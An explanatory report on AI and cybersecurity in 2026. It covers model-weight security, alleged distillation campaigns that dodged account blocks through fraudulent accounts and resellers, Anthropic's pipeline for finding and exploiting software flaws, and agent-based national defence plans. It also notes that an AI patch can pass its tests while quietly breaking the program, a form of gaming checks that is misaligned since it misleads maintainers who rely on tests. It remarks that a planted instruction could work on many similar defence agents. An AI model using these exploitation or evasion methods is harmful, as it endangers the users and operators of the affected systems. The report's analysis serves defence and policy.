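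No leading developer appears to have published an independent audit against RAND's security levels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers from the outside, urged Google DeepMind to set up independent audits and OpenAI to make its safety thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. Developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but an auditor could examine them in confidence and publish only the level reached.

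Reaching SL4 everywhere would be expensive and would slow researchers down. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore proposes starting with the models that developers use internally, including versions whose safeguards they have removed for testing. This seems sensible, because a thief who stole one of these test versions would have no safeguards to bypass.

### The arrest at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a conference-room television and hidden in toilet paper. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company then put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, the camera filmed an engineer coming in and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

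The former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) adds that prosecutors described frequent contact between him and a member of the Saudi royal family but have not charged him with espionage. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on bail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

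OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, the recorder was meant to capture conversations, and encrypting the weights would not have stopped it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), published two months before the discovery, addresses this problem. A developer can keep its weights in one guarded place, but its knowledge of how to train better models is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation. RAND found 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposed a separate set of five security levels for it.

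A criminal can't afford a training run, so stolen weights are worth more to them than a stolen idea. A rival with plenty of computing power might prefer the idea, because it can improve every model the rival trains from then on, while a stolen model will be out of date within months.

Employees are hard to defend against because they have a badge and a reason to be in the building. According to the complaint, the engineer was near the conference room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. Locked rooms and regular sweeps for devices would help, and because they apply to everyone, the company doesn't have to guess which employee to distrust.

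### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities. A company sends prompts x₁, x₂, … to a stronger model and records the answers y₁, y₂, …. It then adjusts the weights θ of its own model to minimise

−Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

which makes those answers as likely as possible. With enough well-chosen prompts, the new model picks up some of the stronger model's skill at, say, writing code.

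A company that distils a competitor's model never holds the original weights. It gets an imperfect copy, and it still needs its own model and the computing power to train it. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the company can pay for the model's answers like any other customer. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaches the terms of service, but that is different from breaking in to steal the weights.

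On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026) announced a joint advisory in which it, the FBI and CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies say that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the allegation that Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from, with traffic switching automatically to another route when a developer blocked one.

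The claim that large-scale distillation took place has fairly good support. Just Security recounts that in February, Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. However, Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't inspect its records.

The agencies go further and call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". This claim is much harder to establish. A few billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text that Reflection AI used to train Beam. Such data can matter far more than its share suggests, because developers use good examples late in training to teach particular skills. But the volume alone doesn't show how capable the Chinese models would have been without it. The agencies make a stronger point about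 cost. DeepSeek became famous for a model that reportedly cost $5.6 million to train, and the agencies say this figure excludes the data it obtained through distillation.

They are more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described it as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese progress. That unease may be part of Washington's motive, but the companies could still have distilled American models.

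Limits on each account's usage do not help much, because Anthropic's figures come to roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a business customer. Developers can do more by sharing information about suspicious accounts, as the agencies recommend. The agencies also suggest altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. As The Next Web points out, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know. If that customer were a water utility, its engineers could be repairing pumps on subtly bad advice, so blocking the account openly would be safer.

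### What the US government offers

Private companies struggle to prepare for attacks by foreign intelligence services partly because they know little about what those services can do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was not yet achievable and would require help from the national security community.

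National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs agencies to help guard leading AI models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The NSA is to contribute through its AI Security Center, alongside the defence and energy departments and the director of national intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the work could include shared information, joint testing and technical support.

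The memorandum instructs agencies to work with developers but does not set a security level that developers must reach. It also tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. That may be worth doing, but each additional place where a model runs must also be protected. Under the executive order of 2 June, developers may submit models for government review before release. The Congressional Research Service raises the concern that federal systems would then hold sensitive details about many models, which could attract attackers.

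Others have begun to work out what the highest security level would require. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. Sella Nevo, who was first author on the 2024 RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the voluntary guidance US agencies issued in October, after incidents that summer, also covers the environments in which developers test their models.

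### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI, including models, data centres and chips, with CISA as the lead agency. The nonprofit argues that public and private services increasingly depend on a handful of models, so one attack could spread across several sectors, and that designation would give AI companies access to federal help (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

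The first premise is true of some services and will probably become true of more. But using AI is different from depending on it. If the water utility's maintenance assistant went offline for a week, engineers would search the manuals themselves and the water would keep flowing. A week without electricity would be far worse. The case is stronger where an organisation has let AI take over a task and no longer has the staff to do it by hand.

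Failures could spread, since an outage or backdoor in a model rented by thousands of companies would affect all of them at once. Johnson cites Iranian drone attacks on Amazon data centres as a warning, though those data centres also run a lot of software unrelated to AI. Theft is a poor example of a failure that spreads, because a developer whose weights are stolen can keep serving its customers. The harm comes later, from what the thief does with the copy.

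Designation as critical infrastructure brings benefits, many of them free, including security software, help with incidents and tailored threat intelligence. A small company that supplies a developer might gain a lot from these. OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, can buy its own software and would benefit mainly from the intelligence, which Memorandum 11 already allows agencies to share. RAND noted in 2024 that several foreign agencies could penetrate American critical infrastructure, so the help given to existing sectors has not reliably kept states out.

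Water is already one of the 16 sectors, but when attackers targeted exposed water systems in July, CISA could only advise the utilities. Designating AI as a sector without providing money or legal powers would probably do as little for AI. The Congressional Research Service found that even the tasks in the June order rely on existing budgets, and that it was unclear how agencies would pay for some of them.

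Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that he expects the government to cover leading models eventually, either in a new sector or through existing ones such as information technology. He also predicted a fight over who would lead. Settling that would help, because a developer that suspects a foreign intelligence service is in its network should know whom to call. But the government could name and fund a lead agency within the information technology sector without creating a seventeenth sector.

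## What AI does in cyber defence

The defensive task at which AI has advanced most is finding software vulnerabilities so that maintainers can fix them before attackers exploit them. A stolen model is valuable partly because it gives attackers the same ability. AI also writes patches, proves that programs lack certain errors, sorts alerts and disconnects suspicious machines, though there is little public evidence on the last two.

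### Finding flaws in code

Security teams have long used fuzzing, in which a program feeds millions of random inputs to software and records the crashes. Fuzzing takes little effort, but it rarely finds a flaw that needs several unusual conditions at once. A language model can read the code, identify likely mistakes and build inputs to test for them.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested how well AI can find and repair software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis, calls it the largest contest so far for building systems that do this without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86%, up from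 37% in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws. The 86% counts a planted flaw if any of the seven systems found it, so an organisation using only one of them should expect a lower rate.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be as small as assessing a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' total spending at $359,000. That comes to about $5,000 for each distinct flaw, planted or real, partly because several systems often found the same one.

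With planted flaws, the organisers know how many there are to find, but such flaws may be easier to spot than ones that have survived years of expert review. In early 2026 Anthropic searched for unknown flaws in heavily tested programs, using Mythos Preview, a model it initially released only to selected organisations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the method:

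1. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine.
2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug.
3. Separate copies of the model each took a file, starting with the highest rated, with a prompt that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability".
4. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions, and reported either nothing or a bug with a working demonstration.
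5. A final copy filtered out bugs that were real but trivial.

AI found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the gaps that the receiving computer hasn't yet confirmed. For each range the receiver reports, the code checked the end but not the start. An attacker could therefore send a start about two billion places away from any sensible value, which made the arithmetic overflow. OpenBSD then treated the start as both below the gap and above everything confirmed so far. It deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. The missing check was harmless by itself, which helps explain why reviewers missed it. The thousand runs that searched OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

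Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at showing that a flaw was serious. Anthropic ran both models on about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took complete control of none. When given known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview wrote 181. Defenders can use such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers can also use them to break in.

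Contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sends the most severe bugs for checking first, so the figure may not hold for the thousands of other bugs it says it has found. Most of the bugs in the study were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and a standard tool can confirm these automatically. False reports are likely to be a bigger problem for bugs that no such tool can confirm, such as a payment page skipping a check.

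Comparisons with rivals are less informative. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several benchmarks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The DARPA finalists and Anthropic both went on to search for real flaws. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). These totals can't be used to rank the systems because they depend on how much code each group searched and how much it spent.

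The best independent field evidence comes from a British government exercise described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Over a month, nine public bodies used leading models to scan their published code. They made 407 findings, and the models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding before staff time. One flaw let anyone hide commands in a comment on a proposed code change, which the department's automation would then run. An attacker could have used this to steal the repository's credentials.

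The staff fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one. But some of the 407 were already known and under control, and the case study doesn't give the number of false alarms or compare the models with a team using ordinary tools. The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams divided the work. One team passed each finding through six AI stages that challenged each other, then a person checked every line.

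### Writing and testing patches

An AI system repairs a flaw by writing a change, rebuilding the program and trying the input that used to crash it. It then runs the project's tests to check whether the change broke anything else. In the 2025 final, the teams' systems patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 80% of those they had found. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also produced 11 patches for real flaws in Java programs, but none for those in C, the language of most operating systems. They had found only six real flaws in C, so the difference may not mean much.

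A patch can pass its tests and still be bad. For example, if a program crashes on some long files, an AI system might fix it by making the program reject every file over a certain length. This stops the crash, and the patch passes if none of the tests uses a long file. The problem may go unnoticed until a user needs a file that the program now rejects, such as an engineer trying to open pump records.

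Someone who knows the program has to review each fix, and AI produces findings faster than people can review them. When Anthropic published its results in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. As AI gets better at finding flaws, getting fixes reviewed and installed becomes harder.

### Proving that an error cannot happen

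A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte files, and a fuzzer trying a million a second would need some 38 billion years to try them all. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input at once. It has historically taken years of expert work, so few projects have used it.

In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, had Claude write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. They started from existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds arbitrary data to part of a library, and turned each test into a statement about the compiled program P:

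for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P(x) exits normally.

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, and a program called Rocq, which rejects any proof with a faulty step, checked it. Nobody therefore has to trust Claude's reasoning, which matters because the proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than people could read, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The article also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

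The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The guarantees have several limits:

- They apply only to the entry points that the tests use, and a library may have many others.
- They assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory.
- They rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. If the model is wrong about how the real machine behaves, the guarantee may fail.
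- Where Claude repaired a bug first, the proof covers the repaired version and not the one that people already have installed.

Most servers and office computers use x86 chips, and a library compiled for x86 has different machine code from one compiled for RISC-V. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers the whole run of one x86 program and says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

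A program that never crashes can still be insecure, like a login page that accepts an empty password. To rule out such flaws, someone must first describe exactly what the program should do, and few programs have such a description. Data compression is an exception because it follows a published standard. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its standard.

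Even with these limits, the proofs are an advance. Memory errors have caused many of the worst vulnerabilities, and removing all of them from a piece of code is better than removing only the ones somebody has found.

### Sorting alerts and detecting intrusions

Real attacks are rare, so the alerts that an intrusion detector raises need sorting, and a language model can do this. It gathers the logs related to each alert, compares the alert with recent maintenance work and known attacks, and reports whether it deserves an analyst's attention.

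Suppose the water utility's network records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. The probability that an alert is real is

(0.99 × 10) ÷ (0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 999,990) ≈ 9.9 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 1%.

The detector is right 99.9% of the time, but about 1,000 of the day's 1,010 alerts are false. Spending five minutes on each alert would take the utility's three-person security team 84 hours of work a day. Catching every malicious event would barely change the workload or the share of alerts that are false. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events.

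An AI sorter that dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 98% of the real alerts would leave the team with about 60 alerts, nearly 10 of them real, which it could check in five hours. That would be a large improvement, though only one alert in six would be real. The sorter may also do worst on the alerts that matter most, since careful intruders try to make their activity look like ordinary maintenance.

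A defender can also accept a lower detection rate. If the 10 malicious events belong to one intrusion, the team only needs to notice one of them. A stricter detector with a 60% chance of catching each event would miss all 10 about 0.01% of the time (0.4¹⁰) if detections were independent. They aren't fully independent, because a technique that hides one step often hides the next. Even so, giving up some detection for far fewer false alarms usually makes sense.

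These rates are invented, and a buyer will struggle to find real ones. Vendors publish detection rates, but the false alarm rate depends on the customer's network. The British trial covered code scanning, while comparable independent field studies of alert sorting appear to be scarce. To estimate these rates on its network, a utility could run a new sorter alongside its analysts for a month and have them recheck a sample of the alerts the sorter dismissed.

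### When to let the system act

An automatic response system can isolate a computer, disable an account or block an address within seconds, while a person woken at night might take half an hour. If an attacker's AI agent tries another route immediately, that delay may determine whether the attacker reaches anything important.

The case for waiting depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss avoided by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting wrongly. Acting at once is worthwhile if

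p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L).

Suppose that wrongly isolating an office laptop costs £100 and that a fast response to a real intrusion saves £10,000. The system should isolate the laptop if the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. For a pump controller, a wrongful shutdown might cost £200,000 and a fast response might save £50,000, so the threshold is 80%. After sorting, about 16% of alerts are real, which is above the laptop's threshold but below the controller's. This supports the compromise suggested earlier for the utility, in which the system isolates the laptop itself but calls someone about the controller.

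But this reasoning leaves out false alarms that an attacker causes on purpose. An attacker who learns that the system isolates any machine sending a certain kind of traffic can fake that traffic so that it appears to come from the utility's own servers, which the system then isolates. The utility can limit the damage with ordinary software that caps how many machines the system may isolate in an hour and lists those it may never isolate without human approval. A cap also slows the response to a real attack that spreads quickly, so staff need a way to raise it.

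The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, takes a similar position in guidance published in May 2026. The guidance describes uses for AI throughout security work, including spotting how several minor weaknesses could combine into an attack and handling many incidents at once. It recommends requiring human approval for actions that have a high impact or change a system's state, and limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the two rules seem to conflict unless a person approves that type of action in advance and the system then applies it.

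Preapproval also helps with what the directorate calls "oversight fatigue", the same problem that faced the clerk with 600 payments to approve. An analyst can think carefully about ten rules, but not about hundreds of actions a day. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published guidance on secure adoption of agentic artificial intelligence systems* (2026) reports that the directorate published further guidance on 24 July, on adopting AI agents securely in cyber defence, following tests by OpenAI.

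### Britain's plan for a national shield

Britain wants to use agents for defence on a much larger scale. In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, announced a blueprint for a national system that would protect critical infrastructure at "machine speed". The target is to have it ready in five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. The NCSC published more detail in July but no timetable, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

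Under the plan, "red" agents would search networks for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six things the system needs:

- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems
- agents that each organisation controls but that can communicate securely with one another
- agents that find and fix vulnerabilities by themselves
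- information sharing between organisations in real time, to detect and contain intruders
- automatic scanning of important British networks from outside
- rapid nationwide measures, such as blocking a malicious website.

Scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC admits that some of the functions need significant research. Blocking known malicious sites is probably the safest place to start, since an operator can reverse a mistake quickly. Even so, a mistaken national block affects more organisations than a mistaken block by one company. If the shield blocks a legitimate supplier, every waterworks that uses the supplier loses access at once.

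Leaving each organisation in control of its agents reduces that danger, because the utility could refuse a change that would stop its pumps. It also means a national response will be only as fast as each owner allows. Similar agents in hundreds of organisations might also share a weakness, so that one planted instruction works on many of them. The NCSC would do well to have its red agents attack the blue agents as well as the networks they protect.

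### Does AI favour defenders or attackers?

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more in the long run, as fuzzing eventually did. The case for defenders has four premises:

1. AI can find most of the flaws that attackers would otherwise use.
2. Defenders can search first, because they have the source code and can check it before release.
3. A patch removes a flaw for everyone who installs it.
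4. Users install patches before attackers exploit the flaws.

Mythos Preview supports the first premise, but finding and fixing "most" flaws may not be enough. Suppose a program has 100 usable flaws, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each. With no defender, the attacker almost certainly finds at least one. If the defender has an independent 90% chance of finding and fixing each flaw, the attacker still has a 39% chance of finding one that remains. If the defender's chance is 99%, the attacker's drops to about 5%. In practice the defender may do better, because similar models tend to find similar flaws, so a defender who runs one first can remove the flaws an attacker would have found. New code also brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching with every release. Proofs are attractive because they can rule out a whole class of errors in the code they cover.

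The second premise holds for a company that maintains its own software, but not for old products whose makers have closed or stopped supporting them. The fourth premise is the weakest. Carlini and colleagues themselves warn that attackers could gain more than defenders in the short term, and Anthropic gave this risk as one reason for limiting the model's release.

The argument that AI favours attackers starts with a point made by the NCSC's Dave Chismon, that attackers lose little when an attack fails, while a defender's mistake can cause an outage. The NCSC accepts in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, but thinks they can still do a lot with it. The delay between finding a flaw and installing the patch also favours attackers, and it matters more if AI speeds up only the finding.

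A third familiar argument is that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender must close them all. This is roughly true of getting in, but an intruder usually has to take several more steps once inside, and the defender may need to notice only one of them.

The two cases are compatible because they apply best to different organisations. A browser maker has the source code, can afford to run the best models, and sends updates to its users automatically. The water utility has controllers whose code it can't see and whose maker may take months to issue a patch. Even with the same AI model as the browser maker, the utility would often learn about a flaw long before it could fix it.

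## Coordinating the reporting and repair of software flaws

A water utility may wait months for a software flaw to be fixed because several organisations have to act one after another, and AI has sped up only some of their work.

A researcher asks an AI model to search a free software library that unpacks email attachments. The model finds that a malformed attachment can make the library run an attacker's code. Two volunteers maintain the library, and Pumpworks, the invented supplier of the utility's maintenance assistant, uses it in its email connector. The repair takes six steps:

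1. The researcher tells the volunteers privately, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. This gives them time to prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw, and many finders promise to publish nothing for 90 days. If nobody replies, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, for example through the CERT Coordination Center's *VINCE*, a reporting portal at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA sponsors.
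2. Someone checks that the flaw is real and new. The Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes how analysts do this for CISA. They search existing records, open a case, put the finder in touch with the maker, and ask the maker to confirm the claim.
3. An authorised organisation assigns a CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. Analysts also give it a severity score.
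4. The volunteers write a patch, test it and release it with a public notice.
5. Pumpworks puts the repaired library into its email connector, tests the result and sends it to customers.
6. The utility installs the update, probably during planned maintenance.

Suppose the AI model needs two hours to find the flaw and one hour to draft a patch. The volunteers take 12 days to confirm the report and 9 to review the patch, Pumpworks takes 21 days, and the utility waits 30 days for its maintenance slot. These delays total 72 days, and a model ten times as fast would save less than three hours. The utility is most at risk during the last 51 days, because the public notice and the patch show attackers where to look.

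AI can also help with the slower steps by reproducing crashes, comparing new reports with old ones, and running patches through thousands of tests. But a volunteer who knows a software library still has to decide whether a patch is right, and an engineer at a waterworks has to decide when a pump can be stopped to install it.

### Why ranking matters more than further discovery

Suppose a software maker receives 400 valid reports of flaws a month but can repair only 150. The backlog grows by 250 a month and reaches 1,500 after six months. Even if the reports then stopped, clearing the backlog would take another ten months.

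If 1 report in 20 concerns a serious flaw, 120 serious flaws arrive in those six months. A team that makes 900 repairs in order of arrival fixes about 45 of them and leaves 75 waiting. If the team could rank the reports perfectly, it would fix all 120 and still have time for 780 others.

If better AI doubles the reports to 800 a month, the team working in order of arrival still makes 900 repairs and fixes only about 45 serious flaws, but now leaves 195 waiting. The team with perfect ranking fixes all 240. More discovery therefore helps only a team that can pick out the serious flaws, and otherwise mainly lengthens the queue.

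Real rankings contain errors, but even a rough one helps. If a ranking flags 90% of the serious flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, a team that receives 400 reports a month, 120 of them about serious flaws, and repairs flagged flaws first will fix about 111 of the serious ones. CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment* describes the data the agency publishes to help teams rank flaws: whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, how much control it gives an attacker, and whether an attacker can automate its use.

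These data can't show how much a flaw matters to a particular organisation. The attachment flaw is urgent for a server that receives email from strangers but almost irrelevant to one that never opens attachments. Attackers can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so it is risky for a team to permanently ignore the lowest-ranked flaws on its list.

### Reports, backlogs and patch times in 2026

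Microsoft fixed 570 numbered vulnerabilities in its July update, a record at the time, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By 2 November the CVE numbers for 2026 had passed 118,000, based on an example in *CISA to federal agencies* (Zorz, 2026). Organisations reserve these numbers in blocks and don't use all of them, so the figure is not a count of flaws.

CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited holds over 1,600 entries, a tiny fraction of all CVE records. Even so, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) that federal agencies miss the catalogue's repair deadlines. He said that even before AI arrived, every security team he had worked with had more repairs than it could complete.

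Nobody seems to publish a total for confirmed flaws that await repair. The closest figure is from Anthropic, which reported in April that under 1% of Mythos Preview's findings had been patched. That was soon after the model found them, so the figure probably overstates the long-term problem.

The security company Mandiant said in March that attackers were exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Customers can't shorten that delay by installing patches faster, though doing so still protects those whom attackers haven't reached yet.

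A CISA directive from June shortened the deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix software flaws, giving them as little as three days for the most dangerous ones. For example, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, describes vulnerabilities that could let hackers take over government web servers without a password. The directive does not apply to water utilities, so it sets no deadline for them.

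Organisations now have less information to help them rank flaws. NIST used to generally add context to public vulnerability records, but now does so for only some of them. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, blames this on lower federal staffing and funding.

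### Gold Eagle

The US government's main response to these problems is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports launched on 14 July 2026. Its mandate comes from the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, decide which need fixing first, and help distribute the patches.

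The Treasury hosts Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the departments of homeland security and defence. Without naming any companies, the White House (2026) said at the launch that open-source partners and infrastructure companies had helped build the system and that it had already begun to take in reports. In *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), SC Media expected Anthropic to take part.

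Gold Eagle is voluntary and cannot require a company to report or fix a flaw. The government built it with existing legal powers and resources. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to install patches, but it had that power before Gold Eagle.

In August CISA described the clearinghouse as software that takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, confirms them and removes duplicates. The reports go through VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon portal. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes, and people with a traditional report should keep using VINCE.

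### What critics doubted

A month after Gold Eagle's launch, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it confirmed reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she doubted that it could stop duplicate scanning, because it could only coordinate the people taking part.

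Duplicate reports are likely because similar models tend to find similar flaws. If ten companies run the same model on the attachment library, the two volunteers may get ten differently worded reports about one bug. Gold Eagle can merge these only if it receives them, and most people will still go to the software's maker first. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, expects finders to use the clearinghouse mainly for flaws that need national coordination. That would make it more useful for a bug in thousands of products than for a bug in one.

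The volunteers' bigger problem is that nobody pays them to read reports. A company that sends them a tested patch has done much of the work, and Cybersecurity Dive suggests that experts in the clearinghouse could help maintainers with repairs. Krell objects that coordination "does not create the engineers" needed to install fixes. The June order told officials to look for federal grant money for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. Given the backlog, money for maintainers would probably do more good.

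CERT/CC, the team behind VINCE, may also be short of staff. Moussouris said it didn't have the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months for review. Its host, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, said AI would analyse and rank reports before they reached the team. This should help with sorting, but the team will still need staff if it must contact hundreds of makers and settle disagreements between them.

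It is also unclear who is in charge. Banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which gives the Treasury some reason to be involved, but Moussouris said the department had neither the mission nor the relationships for this work. She said researchers and software makers have built trust with CERT/CC over decades and also have working relationships with CISA. Alex Stamos, then security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead of building something new. In November the White House was reorganising its cyber operations and policy after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026), so the arrangements may change again.

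A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target, because an intruder who breaks into VINCE might learn about flaws in hundreds of products instead of just one company's. November's incident was at FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, but no public evidence connects it to Gold Eagle, whose reports are stored in a system at Carnegie Mellon. Still, the operators could limit what an intruder could take by asking for a working exploit only when they need one and deleting it once most users have the patch.

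Private groups have started similar projects, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Stamos said the private sector was doing well enough without the government, while Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hoped the projects would work together. Unlike these groups, the government has intelligence about what foreign states and criminals are trying to attack. Gold Eagle's most useful job may be to use that intelligence to tell a waterworks which three of its 200 pending patches to install this week.

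It is hard to establish whether it has done so. The government appears to have published no figures on the reports Gold Eagle has handled, the resulting patches or the time saved. Moussouris had urged it to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Wiley's September alert still described the clearinghouse as getting under way.

### Legal protection for companies that share

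A company that reports a flaw to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse may worry that a customer will sue it or that a regulator will use the report against it. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that industry participation could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

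The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share threat information under its terms with the government or each other. The law also exempts this information from public disclosure requests. Wiley advises companies to check whether everything they do with Gold Eagle qualifies. The law covers threat information and defensive measures, and Congress wrote it long before the clearinghouse existed.

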